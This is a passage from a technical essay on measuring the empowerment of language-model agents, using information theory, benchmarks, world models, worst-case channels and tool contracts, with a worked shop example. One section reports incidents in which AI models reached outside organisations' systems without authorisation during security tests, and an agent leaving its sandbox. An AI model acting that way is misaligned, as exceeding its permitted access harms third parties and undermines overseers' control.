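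For language-model agents, this reply must be adjusted to count only text that comes from outside the agent. The harness feeds the whole exchange back to the model, so its literal sensor reading is the transcript, including its own earlier messages. Without the adjustment, the agent is close to the "Greek Gods" of Salge and colleagues, and the calculation gives nothing more informative than 830 bits.

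Abel and colleagues build this separation into their framework. They assume an interface consisting of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is any function that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any function that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation. They don't require a state or the Markov property, the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. A language-model agent satisfies these assumptions if messages and replies have a maximum length.

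Their measure starts from directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For n actions and the n observations that follow them, it is

I(A(1:n) → O(1:n)) = Σ I(A(1:i) ; O(i) | O(1:i−1)), summed over i from 1 to n

Each term measures how much the actions up to step i reveal about observation i, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. Directed information differs from ordinary mutual information when an agent reacts to what it reads. Suppose a customer names one of two orders at random, the agent repeats the name, and the customer then says something unrelated. The agent's messages and the customer's messages share one bit of mutual information, because the agent copied a random choice. The directed information from the agent to the customer is zero, because nothing the agent wrote helped predict what the customer wrote next. The directed information from the customer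 to the agent is one bit. Massey's quantity obeys a conservation law, under which the directed information in the two directions always adds up to the mutual information.

Massey's version requires two sequences of equal length that both begin at the start of the interaction. The generalised directed information of Abel and colleagues takes any window of actions, from step a to step b, and any window of observations, from step c to step d:

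I(A(a:b) → O(c:d)) = Σ I(A(a:min(b,i)) ; O(i) | A(1:a−1), O(1:i−1)), summed over i from max(a,c) to d

The terms after the vertical bar exclude influence from other sources. For example, if an early message caused both a later message and a later reply, the correlation between that later message and the reply does not count as influence. The value is zero whenever the action window begins after the observation window ends.

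Suppose the order-handling agent attaches a random 20-token note to order 3 in its first message and looks that order up in its fifth. If the action window is the first message and the observation window is the fifth reply, the generalised directed information is 332 bits, the whole content of the note. If the agent had already looked up the order in its third message, the fifth reply would reveal nothing new about the first message, and the value would be zero. The observation window would have to include the third reply to capture the first message's influence.

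Abel and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum of this quantity over a set of allowed agents. They present the 2005 definition as the special case in which the allowed agents follow fixed scripts. The quantity is zero for every agent if the environment ignores the agent's actions, as it should be when broken tools return nothing.

Even without a model of the world's states, empowerment has a definite value once the interface, the environment's response function, the allowed agents and the windows are fixed. This largely answers the complaint that it is ill-defined without such a model. The value is still hard to calculate, because the response function gives a probability for every reply after every possible history, and most histories of a real conversation occur once or never. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, call directed information very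 difficult to optimise directly, even in the standard setting with known states. They mapped directed information exhaustively in a world with two states and two actions, by trying policies in steps of 0.01, and their largest test world was a grid of 35 cells.

Researchers also disagree about what to count once an agent can react. Tiomkin and colleagues maximise the information that the actions and intermediate sensor readings together carry about the final reading. Suppose a random number appears on a screen and stays there, whatever the agent does. The intermediate reading predicts the final one perfectly, so their measure equals the number's full entropy, while directed information is zero. They acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise in the process. They chose it partly because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute it, and they note that dropping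 the intermediate readings would isolate the effect of the actions. In deterministic worlds, their measure agrees with the original one.

Coarse-graining is also less predictable here, because leaving out details can make the agent appear to have influence it never had. The data processing argument assumes that the actions come from a source independent of the world, but in a recorded conversation they don't. Suppose a customer names one of two orders at random, the agent repeats the name, and the customer repeats it again. By Massey's formula, the agent's directed information is zero for the complete record, since the customer's first message already predicts the second. If an analyst drops the first message, the agent's message becomes the only predictor of what the customer writes, and the value rises to one bit.

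### What observations leave out and what they exaggerate

Suppose the shop adds a test tool that returns whatever text the agent sends it. With a 40-token argument, the agent can produce 10²⁰⁰ different replies, which gives 664 bits, about 190 times its empowerment over order statuses. Yet the tool changes nothing that anyone else will notice. Error messages that quote the faulty call and confirmations that repeat a note in full have the same effect. Waiting longer before reading the sensor doesn't help, because the agent can call the echo tool in its last message.

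An e-mail tool has the opposite problem. Suppose it returns "sent" whatever the message contains. The agent can write to a supplier to confirm a contract, end it, or order a thousand extra parts, but the differences between these messages add nothing to its empowerment unless the supplier answers before the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this consequence for the patient's neuron, but it is harder to accept in a measure of how much an automated assistant can affect other people.

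Business software already produces such cases. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage internal requests and equipment, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee, and both calls return a success message. The first assignment takes the employee over a limit of three items, which triggers a rule that lowers the employee's security clearance. The lower clearance triggers another rule, which takes away equipment the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The agent doesn't see the change in clearance or the removal of equipment. Agents' success rates rose by up to a factor of seven when the replies included a log of database changes.

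Adding the log would also change the agent's observation-based empowerment, even though its actions would have the same effects as before. That makes sense for a measure of perceived control, but measuring what the agent can do to the employee's records requires using the database itself as the outcome.

Observations and environment states each contain information the other lacks, so empowerment computed over one doesn't limit empowerment computed over the other. Echoed text appears in the observations but doesn't change the order database, and the supplier's decision changes the world without the agent ever observing it.

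### Software whose state is well defined

Sometimes a designer has already decided what the state is. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer-service jobs that resemble the order-handling example. The retail version has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has seven tools that change the database and eight that don't. The state is the contents of the database, which the agent can access only through its tools. Each tool is a deterministic Python function, so the same call on the same database always produces the same reply and the same new database. For this part of the environment, the possible states and the effects of every call are known exactly.

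The other part is the customer, played by a language model. Yao and colleagues define the customer's state as the model's instructions plus the conversation so far, and the model's responses are random. If the analyst includes this state among the outcomes, every message to the customer produces a different state, so empowerment becomes trivial, as it does when the transcript is the state. The customer's satisfaction or decision to stay with the shop might be a better outcome, but the simulation has no variable for either.

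The benchmark's own scoring avoids this difficulty. It mainly compares the final database with a target database, and in some tasks also checks that the agent has told the customer certain facts. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses only the database comparison and calls it final-state evaluation, in which many different conversations count as correct if they end in an equivalent state. People already use this coarse-graining, although it ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction. It is also much coarser than the database. If the only outcomes are "matches the target" and "doesn't match", empowerment can't exceed one bit.

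Taking the whole database as the outcome would bring back the problem with the notes. The retail agent can change customers' addresses, which contain free text. Unless the tool accepts only real addresses, most of the agent's empowerment would come from being able to type nonsense into that field. A database provides a definite list of states, but the analyst still has to decide which fields matter.

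Computer code looks like an even clearer case, because what an assistant changes is itself text. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) takes the program text at each moment as the state. The assistant suggests some code, and the programmer accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. After accepting or rejecting, the programmer adds a token. These choices determine the next state exactly.

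Ellis and colleagues are interested in the empowerment of the programmer whom the assistant is supposed to help. They give the usual state-space definition, then turn to something they can use in training. The usual definition would be a poor guide, as the capacity for a single step shows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the programmer can reach 200,001 different states by accepting the suggestion and adding any token, rejecting it and adding any token, or finishing. The state is well defined, but the capacity is 17.6 bits for every unfinished program and every non-empty suggestion, so an excellent suggestion scores no better than a useless one.

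Ellis and colleagues work with effective empowerment instead, which depends on what people write. A programmer typing routine code has little of it, because the next tokens are easy to predict. The researchers therefore train the assistant to supply the longest continuation that a language model finds sufficiently predictable, and to stop where the programmer faces a real choice. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to the comparison assistant 78 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that effective empowerment is useful for designing assistants. It doesn't support using the capacity over program texts, because the method relies on how predictable human writing is, and the capacity doesn't depend on that.

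Program text is also too detailed a description of state for many purposes. Renaming a variable in a program produces a new state, although the program still does the same thing. An analyst who cares about what the program does would have to treat programs that behave alike as one state, for example by running the same tests on each, and the empowerment value would then depend on the choice of tests.

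### Whether a learned world model could fill the gap

Calculating empowerment requires both a well-defined state and the probability of each next state after each action. Companies rarely have these probabilities written down. In reinforcement learning, a world model approximates them. If capable agents had to learn such a model to act well, it might be possible to extract it and use it to compute empowerment.

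Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's behaviour does determine a model of the world under certain conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and accept goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal of up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

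The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose one wants to know the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent may pursue either of two goals, and each goal requires a different first move. Both goals involve taking action a in state s many times. One succeeds if s′ follows at most k times, and the other succeeds if it follows more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed, so its first move shows whether it expects s′ to follow more or less often than k. Repeating the question with different values of k reveals the point at which the agent switches, and hence an estimate of P. The error of this estimate is at most

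√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 50 per cent, goals of up to 51 steps and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.105. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, it falls to about 0.024. For a transition with a probability of 1 per cent, the 51-step bound is 0.021, about twice the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that agents needn't learn such rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model.

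They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as the formula predicts. The result therefore seems to hold under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, at least in small environments.

Those conditions are still hard for language-model agents to meet. The order-handling agent can't reopen a cancelled order, so it can't get from every state to every other, and the theorem doesn't cover even this small shop. Real agents also can't see the whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, doesn't require full observation and allows agents that act at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also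 shows that much simpler goals are enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that doesn't act at random.

As Cifuentes discusses, the extension applies even if the agent receives the same observation in every state. The goals in the proof refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it, and after the first move its best strategy is mostly to act at random. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. People's instructions to language-model agents refer to only some features of the world, so the theorem offers no guarantee about the rest.

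*World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, and that the original theorem doesn't show which transitions a particular agent has learned accurately. It replaces the global guarantee with guarantees for individual transitions, which would help someone compute empowerment for a small part of an environment where the agent had proved competent.

A more basic limit on the theorem's use for empowerment is that the analyst must already have a list of states. Asking the agent about the move from s to s′ requires a list that contains both. The probabilities the analyst extracts will depend on whether that list counts only order statuses or also includes the notes. The theorem may help with the complaint that nobody can compute the value, but it doesn't address the original complaint that the list of states is arbitrary.

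Researchers also train world models directly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that take a situation and a proposed action and write out the result, such as the next web page or a tool's reply. Its definition of a world model doesn't require a fixed list of states. The survey describes textual states as ambiguous and notes that there is rarely a single right description of what happens next. To turn such a model into a table of probabilities, an analyst would have to generate many descriptions and decide which ones refer to the same outcome.

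The accuracy of next-state predictions varies greatly with the environment. In *From Word to World* (2025), trained models predicted the next state correctly 99 per cent of the time in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and 98 per cent of the time in SciWorld, a game about science experiments. On StableToolBench, which involves calling a wide range of online tools, they scored 49 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit. *MemWM* (2026) argues that scores based on the wording of predictions can hide errors in the facts that matter for the next decision, and instead compares selected facts about each benchmark's world. This method requires someone to choose which facts count, as the analyst of the shop does.

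Empowerment is especially sensitive to model errors because it is a maximum, and the search for the best mixture of actions gives weight to any message that seems to have a distinctive effect, real or not. Suppose a learned model of the shop wrongly predicts that looking up an order marks it as reviewed, and the analyst counts that mark as a change of status. The ten look-ups then add ten outcomes, and one-message empowerment rises from 3.46 to 4.39 bits. The search must also cover messages that no agent normally sends, and Li and colleagues report that simulators drift away from the real environment when agents reach unfamiliar situations. One remedy they describe is to put a database behind the simulator, which restores a definite state because the designer has chosen the tables.

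Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, come closer to what an analyst would need. Their agent experiments with a ServiceNow environment of nine tables and 25 hidden rules, and records what it finds as explicit conditions and effects. A language model then uses these notes to predict which fields a new action will change. While building the notes, the agent can read the rule definitions, which not every outsider could do. Across three language models, the overlap between predicted and actual changes averaged 82 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for an agent that looked up the rules afresh for each question. When Mishra and colleagues ran the notes as a program, without a language model to interpret them, the overlap was 61 per cent.

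Mishra and colleagues also changed the rules over time, which violates the theorem's assumption of fixed transition probabilities. All three models updated their notes when a rule changed and added new rules when they appeared. But when the rule that recalculated an item's total price was switched off, none of the models removed that rule from its notes. An analyst who computed empowerment from those notes would credit the agent with an effect on the total that it no longer had.

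## The open internet and other software as the environment

The figures for the order-handling agent all assume that the shop's tools behave the same way every time. The definition of empowerment requires something like this assumption. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* points out that calculating capacity varies only the choice of actions and keeps the probability of each outcome for each action fixed. The search for the best mixture of actions therefore uses the same probabilities throughout.

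An agent that browses the web or runs programs may not have a single table of transition probabilities. Websites change while it works, other people and programs react to it, its operators may not know which machines it can reach, and the programs it starts may never finish. An analyst can respond by averaging over what is unknown, planning for the worst case, or measuring only what the agent's tools return.

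### Tools and websites that change

Tools can change without notice. Over 77 days, *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 16 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. At every check from day 22 onwards, the same seven tools behaved differently from how they had at the start, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Another tool, which lists the folders it may open, changed its answer on day 69 because of a change on the researchers' own computer. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 20.7 per cent of remotely hosted servers were unavailable and that developers had deleted or replaced 54.6 per cent of the tools in public code repositories. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that results on live websites also vary with the agent's location, the time of the run and temporary changes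 on the sites' servers.

A changing rule doesn't by itself make empowerment ill-defined, because empowerment has a separate value for each starting state, and the analyst can include the date or the software version in that state. Given how every tool behaves on a particular day, that day's empowerment is definite. But it is hard to find out how the tools behave. Last month's records may describe tools that have since changed, so collecting more of them doesn't necessarily improve an estimate. MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, an early plan for the method that Song and colleagues later published, lists this among the obstacles to measurement.

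There are two ways to average over an unknown condition, and they give different answers. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent that knows the state of the world, r, from one that doesn't. For the agent that knows, one calculates empowerment in each state and averages the results. For the agent that doesn't, one first averages the effects of each action,

p(s|a) = Σ p(s|a,r) p(r), summed over r

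and then takes the capacity of the resulting channel. This second value can't exceed the first, and it can be zero when the first is not. An agent with partial knowledge falls somewhere between.

Averaging needs probabilities, and nobody knows the probability that a website will redesign its checkout page tomorrow. Information theory has a way to do without them. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian (1959), in *The Capacity of a Class of Channels*, generalised capacity to the case where one method of sending and reading messages must work for every channel in a class. The same three researchers introduced the arbitrarily varying channel, whose condition can change at every use in any pattern, even one that an opponent chooses in order to disrupt communication. Pereg and Steinberg (2017), in *A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information*, give its capacity as

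C = max over p(x) of min over q(s) of I(X;Y)

Here q(s) is the probability the opponent assigns to condition s. The sender picks the best mixture of inputs, and the opponent then picks the most damaging mixture of conditions. The result is the same if the opponent picks first.

Two invented problems at the shop show how far these values can differ. In one, a software update renumbers the ten orders, and every renumbering is equally likely. In the other, the cancellation tool is down for one message in five, at random, and a call during an outage has no effect. The figures below follow from the definitions and are not published results. Because the worst-case capacities concern repeated use, the figures assume that the shop reopens every order after each message.

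| What the analyst assumes | Renumbered orders | Outages |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the current condition | 3.46 bits | 2.77 bits |
| The agent doesn't know it, and the analyst averages the effects | 1 bit | 2.66 bits |
| Worst case, one unknown condition that never changes | 3.46 bits | 0 bits |
| Worst case, a new condition for every message | 1 bit | 0 bits |

After an unknown renumbering, the agent still controls whether it cancels an order but not which one, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the new numbering never changes, the agent can learn it from a few test messages, and the long-run value returns to 3.46 bits per message. Outages reduce the worst-case value more, because the tool might never work.

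A worst-case value is definite once someone has listed the permitted conditions. On the open internet, any realistic list includes a broken tool, so the value is zero and therefore trivial. Pereg and Steinberg also describe versions that limit what the opponent may do. If the opponent can take the tool down for at most one message in five on average, the worst case rises to 2.66 bits. But the analyst has to choose that limit, and a limit of one in ten would give a different value.

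Researchers who need a fixed rule for what actions do often build an environment that has one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests web agents on 1,800 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. Each environment starts from a fixed random seed, so the same actions always have the same effects. This gives those ten websites a definite rule, but it doesn't determine the agent's empowerment on the live web.

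### People and programs that respond

Some changes to the environment are responses to agents. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that CAPTCHAs and other tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors will become more restrictive. What an agent can do on such a site depends on how the site treats agents.

The standard way to handle another party is to average out its actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a person and a robot who act at the same time, so that the next state depends on both. To obtain a channel from the person's actions alone, they calculate

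p(s′|s,a) = Σ π(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b), summed over b

Here a is the person's action, b is the robot's, and π(b|s) is the probability that the robot chooses b in state s. The result is an ordinary channel for one agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the maximum always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. But the robot's policy π is now part of the channel, so they write the person's empowerment relative to that policy.

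Suppose a supervising program at the shop must approve every cancellation. If it approves everything, the order-handling agent's empowerment is still 3.46 bits. If it approves four requests in five at random, the channel is the same as with the outages, and empowerment is 2.66 bits. If it reads the requests and refuses to cancel three important customers' orders, eight outcomes are possible, and empowerment is 3 bits (in this case, π must also depend on a). The agent, its tools and the database are the same in all three cases.

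Each of these values is definite if the supervisor follows the same policy however the agent behaves. Maximising over the agent's behaviour makes this assumption less plausible. To reach 3.46 bits, the agent would have to cancel an order in ten messages out of eleven, and a real supervisor would soon stop approving its requests. If an action's effects depend on how often the agent takes it, there is no fixed channel whose capacity can be calculated. This objection is derived from the definition rather than taken from a published source.

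Measuring empowerment at the tool interface solves much of this problem. In the framework of Abel and colleagues, the response function depends on the whole history, so it can describe a supervisor who becomes suspicious after the third cancellation, or a tool that changes every Tuesday. Empowerment then has a definite value again. The function still doesn't cover a supervisor who responds to the agent's general habits rather than to the history, for example by reading the agent's prompt before the conversation starts.

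Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, their term for how much a system's inputs can influence its outputs. If the environment consists of a supplier's chatbot, the agent's empowerment also measures how easily the chatbot can be swayed. The supplier can therefore change the agent's empowerment by replacing the chatbot.

Matters get harder when two agents affect the same outcome and the analyst wants a value for each. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, model this situation as a multiple-access channel, in which two senders share one output. If A and B are the agents' actions and R is the next state, the information rates available to the two agents satisfy

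R_A ≤ I(A;R|B), R_B ≤ I(B;R|A), R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

The result is a region of possible pairs instead of one number per agent. Suppose two agents can each send the warehouse a reminder or stay silent, and the only outcome is how many reminders arrive. Either agent can have 1 bit of influence, but together they can't have more than 1.5 bits, because when one reminder arrives, nobody can tell who sent it. The first agent has 1 bit if the second always stays silent, but 0.5 bits if the second sends a reminder half the time.

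The first two inequalities assume that each agent's action is known when the other's influence is measured. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that an agent can't know what another is doing at the same moment unless they share some source of information. If the two agents coordinate their reminders, they can make the three outcomes equally likely, which raises the joint total from 1.5 to 1.58 bits. The agents produce that gain together, and the definition of single-agent empowerment has no rule for dividing it between them.

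Shah and colleagues likewise write that the single-agent formulation "does not extend directly" to several interacting agents. The agents' best mixtures of actions depend on one another, because each agent's actions disturb the others. Their method finds each agent's best response in turn, treating the other agents' actions as noise, and repeats until no agent can gain by changing its mixture alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Under certain conditions, the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. This restores a definite value for each agent, but only if every agent acts to maximise the capacity of its own channel, which customers and search engines do not.

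If the second agent is an opponent, the formula for arbitrarily varying channels gives the first agent 0.5 bits in the reminder example. That figure assumes the sender and the reader share a random key the opponent doesn't know. Without the key, the opponent can imitate the sender, and the reader can't tell whose reminders carry the message. Pereg and Steinberg report Rudolf Ahlswede's theorem that, when nothing limits the opponent, the capacity without a shared key either equals the capacity with one or is zero, as it is here. State-space empowerment involves no reader, so its definition doesn't determine whether to use 0.5 bits or zero.

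### Uncertainty about what the agent can reach

An analyst also has to know which systems the agent's actions affect, and the people running the agent can be wrong about this. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt stated which systems belonged to the exercise.

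Anyone who calculated empowerment from the written description of these tests would have included only the simulated systems. Anthropic had to work out afterwards which runs had been connected. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access, and one of them contained the fourth incident. A later scan covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. (An agent has also left its web sandbox during an empowerment study.)

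The models' own conclusions were no more reliable. One model spent considerable time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was on a full replica. It stopped when it later realised its mistake, but usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

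State-space empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Throughout these tests, the relevant channel included the real internet, whether or not anyone knew it. The uncertainty is therefore mainly a reason why people may be unable to calculate the agent's empowerment. Even when everyone knows how the systems are connected, the analyst still has to decide where to stop counting effects, because they can continue from one system to the next.

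Averaging here gives a number that isn't very helpful. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the order-handling agent can post any 40-token text on a public website. Its one-message empowerment is 664 bits if it can and 3.46 bits if it can't. The average is about 10 bits, which is far from both values.

The worst-case capacity is 3.46 bits, which is the capacity when the connection is closed. An engineer who needs a guaranteed rate of communication can use this figure. Someone worried about what the agent might do needs the largest capacity under any condition that might hold, which is 664 bits. That maximum is also definite, but only for a given list of possible connections, and the incidents involved a connection that the test's designers hadn't intended.

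Measuring empowerment at the tool interface removes the need to specify the systems behind the tools. A perfect replica of the internet would return the same text as the real one, so empowerment over the replies would be the same in both. The measure therefore can't be used to distinguish a harmless exercise from an attack on a real company.

### Programs that may never finish

Many agents can write and run programs, and it is sometimes impossible to predict what a program will do. The standard idealisation of a computer is the Turing machine, which has unlimited storage and never makes an error. No procedure can decide, for every program on such a machine, whether the program eventually finishes. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

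This result, the undecidability of the halting problem, also applies to empowerment. Suppose the order-handling agent can only start a fixed program P or do nothing. P changes no orders while it runs, and cancels order 3 if it finishes. The outcome is whether order 3 ever changes status. Empowerment is 1 bit if P finishes and zero if it runs forever. A procedure that calculated empowerment correctly for every P would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

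Empowerment still has a definite value for each program, so the argument supports the complaint that it can't always be computed, but not the complaint that it is arbitrary. Some cases may be easy to compute. If the agent still has its ordinary cancellation tool, for example, it can reach order 3 whatever P does. An analyst who considers P equally likely to finish or run forever could average the two cases, which gives the same channel as the faulty lamp. That channel has a capacity of 0.322 bits, although the true value is either 0 or 1 bit.

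*Shannon Meets Turing* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2020) proves a related result for much simpler systems, channels whose output depends on the input and on a state that can carry over from one use to the next. Even with only two inputs, two outputs and two states, no algorithm can calculate the capacity of every such channel, and for some margins of error no algorithm can even approximate it. With a single state, the capacity is computable. These results concern capacity over unlimited use. But for a fixed number of steps, an analyst with a complete table of effects can use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate empowerment to any desired accuracy.

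A time limit avoids the halting problem. If the harness stops every program after an hour, an analyst can run P for an hour and observe the result. The limit must apply to computing time rather than to the number of messages, because a single message can start a program that runs indefinitely. The limit also excludes anything the agent could achieve only with a longer run.

Real computers have finite storage, which also removes the problem in principle. A deterministic program running alone on a machine with N bits of storage has at most 2ᴺ possible states. Within that many steps, it must either finish or return to an earlier state and loop forever. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them all.

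By the same count, empowerment over the machine's contents is at most N bits, which is 8 billion bits for one gigabyte. An agent allowed to write any file could come close to this limit with about ten million 50-token messages. The number is definite, but it mainly measures the size of the disk, much as the 335 bits mainly measured the length of the notes.

Whatever program the agent starts, its empowerment over one message is still at most 830 bits, the limit set by the number of possible messages. This limit concerns the variety of effects, not their size. A message that starts a program to delete the shop's entire database adds at most one to the number of distinct outcomes.

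## Counting what an agent's tool calls can reach

An analyst who can't list the states of a machine or a website can usually list the agent's tools. The analyst can then describe the world more simply, using only what the tools need and what they bring about, such as a customer number, an open session or a cancelled order. Working out which of these the agent can reach takes little computation. Researchers who build tool-using agents already write most of the necessary descriptions for other purposes.

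### Five tools, worked to the end

A tool contract lists what a tool requires to run and what it produces. The idea goes back to STRIPS, a 1971 method for automated planning. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) give each tool a set of requirements R and a set of effects E, along with a description, a cost and a risk level. If the current state s contains everything in R, running the tool adds E to the state, giving s ∪ E.

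Suppose another agent at the shop has these five tools.

| Tool | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Find customer | E-mail address | Customer number |
| Log in | Staff password | Open session |
| List orders | Customer number | Order number |
| Cancel order | Order number and open session | Cancelled order |
| Refund order | Cancelled order and manager's code | Refund |

The agent starts with a customer's e-mail address and a staff password. To find everything it can reach, the analyst adds the effects of every tool whose requirements are met, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The first round adds the customer number and the open session. The second adds the order number, because the agent can list a customer's orders only after it has found the customer. The third adds the cancelled order. The procedure stops in the fourth round because the only remaining tool, the refund tool,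 requires a manager's code that the agent doesn't have. The agent can use four of its five tools and obtain four new items.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) calls the result the closure of the starting set. Spera gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tool descriptions, and has filed a provisional patent on the method. In an example about booking a trip to Paris, the agent starts with the traveller's request and profile and reaches all twelve listed capabilities in five rounds. The last capability it reaches is a discounted package, which needs a flight, a hotel and an insurance policy.

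A tool can be used only once all its requirements are met. If the analyst drew a separate arrow from each item to every tool that uses it, the cancelled order would seem to be enough for the refund, even without the manager's code. Spera found joint requirements like this in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, although a program inferred the dependencies in one collection.

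### From reachable items to bits

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of calls has a single result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within the horizon. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) explains that the agent attains this value by picking one sequence of calls for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

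This is a count of states, though, and the closure contains items. In the five-tool example, a state is a combination of items. The agent can reach only seven of the 16 combinations of the four new items, because the requirements rule out the rest. For instance, it can't have an order number without a customer number. The values below follow from the definitions if the agent may also stop early.

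| Calls allowed | Reachable combinations | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 3 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 4 or more | 7 | 2.81 bits |

Empowerment depends on which combinations of items an agent can produce, not just on how many items it can reach. If an agent can cancel ten orders in any combination, it has 1,024 possible outcomes and an empowerment of 10 bits. If a shop rule allows it to cancel each order only after the previous one, it has 11 outcomes and 3.46 bits. The closure contains the same ten cancellations in both cases. In general, when each tool produces one item, items never disappear and the agent has enough time, its empowerment over n reachable items is between log₂(n + 1) and n bits.

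The closure also mixes what the agent learns, such as a customer number, with what it changes. If an analyst cares only about whether the order ends up cancelled, there are two outcomes and the value is 1 bit. The other three items still matter, because without them the value would be zero.

Contracts are attractive mainly because they group many detailed outcomes into one. The original order-handling agent had a one-message empowerment of 335 bits when every possible note counted as a separate outcome. A contract for the note tool would probably describe its result only as "a note on the order". One message could then cancel one of ten orders, put a note on one of ten orders, or do neither, which makes 21 outcomes, or 4.39 bits. This number is far more sensible, but it depends on how somebody chose to word the contract.

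One could instead look for reachable states by sampling action sequences at random. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) does this for deterministic worlds and takes the logarithm of the number of states found. It recommends the method when there are far fewer states than sequences. The sample has to reach every state at least once, though it needn't reach them equally often. If the five-tool agent makes four calls at random, only 3 of the 625 possible sequences cancel the order. A sample of 100 sequences would miss the cancellation about 62 per cent of the time, whereas the closure procedure finds it in the third round.

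### Where the contracts come from

Software documentation normally explains how to call a tool, but not what has to be true beforehand or what changes afterwards. *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) started from an existing graph of tools, their inputs and outputs, and which outputs could serve as inputs to other tools. The graph lacked the tools' effects on the environment, such as a message having been sent, and conditions that aren't inputs, such as being logged in. A language model proposed these effects and conditions from the documentation, and human experts checked them.

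The resulting graph helped agents plan. On AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps, a standard agent completed 48.8 per cent of the ordinary test tasks. Zhai and colleagues report 63.1 per cent for their method in one table and 67.1 per cent in another, apparently for the same model and tasks. Either figure suggests that the graph captures some of what the tools can do together.

Having experts check every tool is expensive, so Babu and Iyer's *Contract2Tool* (2026) tested whether language models could infer contracts on their own. The test used 100 invented tools for which Babu and Iyer had already written correct contracts. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, a planning program picked the right next tool in 84.1 per cent of 283 steps. When the model also had records of the state before and after each call, the figure rose to 100 per cent. But those records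 came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they probably covered the effects that the test required.

Several models recorded the effect of a calendar search as a list of events, as its description said, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event. A mistake like this makes every later call that depends on the result look unreachable. If the contract for the shop's order-listing tool said "list of orders" instead of "order number", the procedure would count every cancellation as impossible.

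Babu and Iyer acknowledge that the contracts they count as correct are correct only for their benchmark. They fixed the vocabulary in advance, but one could reasonably describe a search tool as producing a list, an identifier or both. Their approach therefore replaces the choice of states, which made empowerment arbitrary, with a choice of vocabulary. Somebody still has to make that choice, but it is more manageable because a vocabulary of a few hundred items is short enough to publish and argue about.

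### Permissions

A contract for a cancellation tool doesn't usually specify whose orders the agent may cancel. That information is in a permission graph, which *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines as a set of links showing which parties may access or influence which others. Both users and the agent have links. For example, if the graph links user A to A's calendar but not to B's, A can open only A's calendar.

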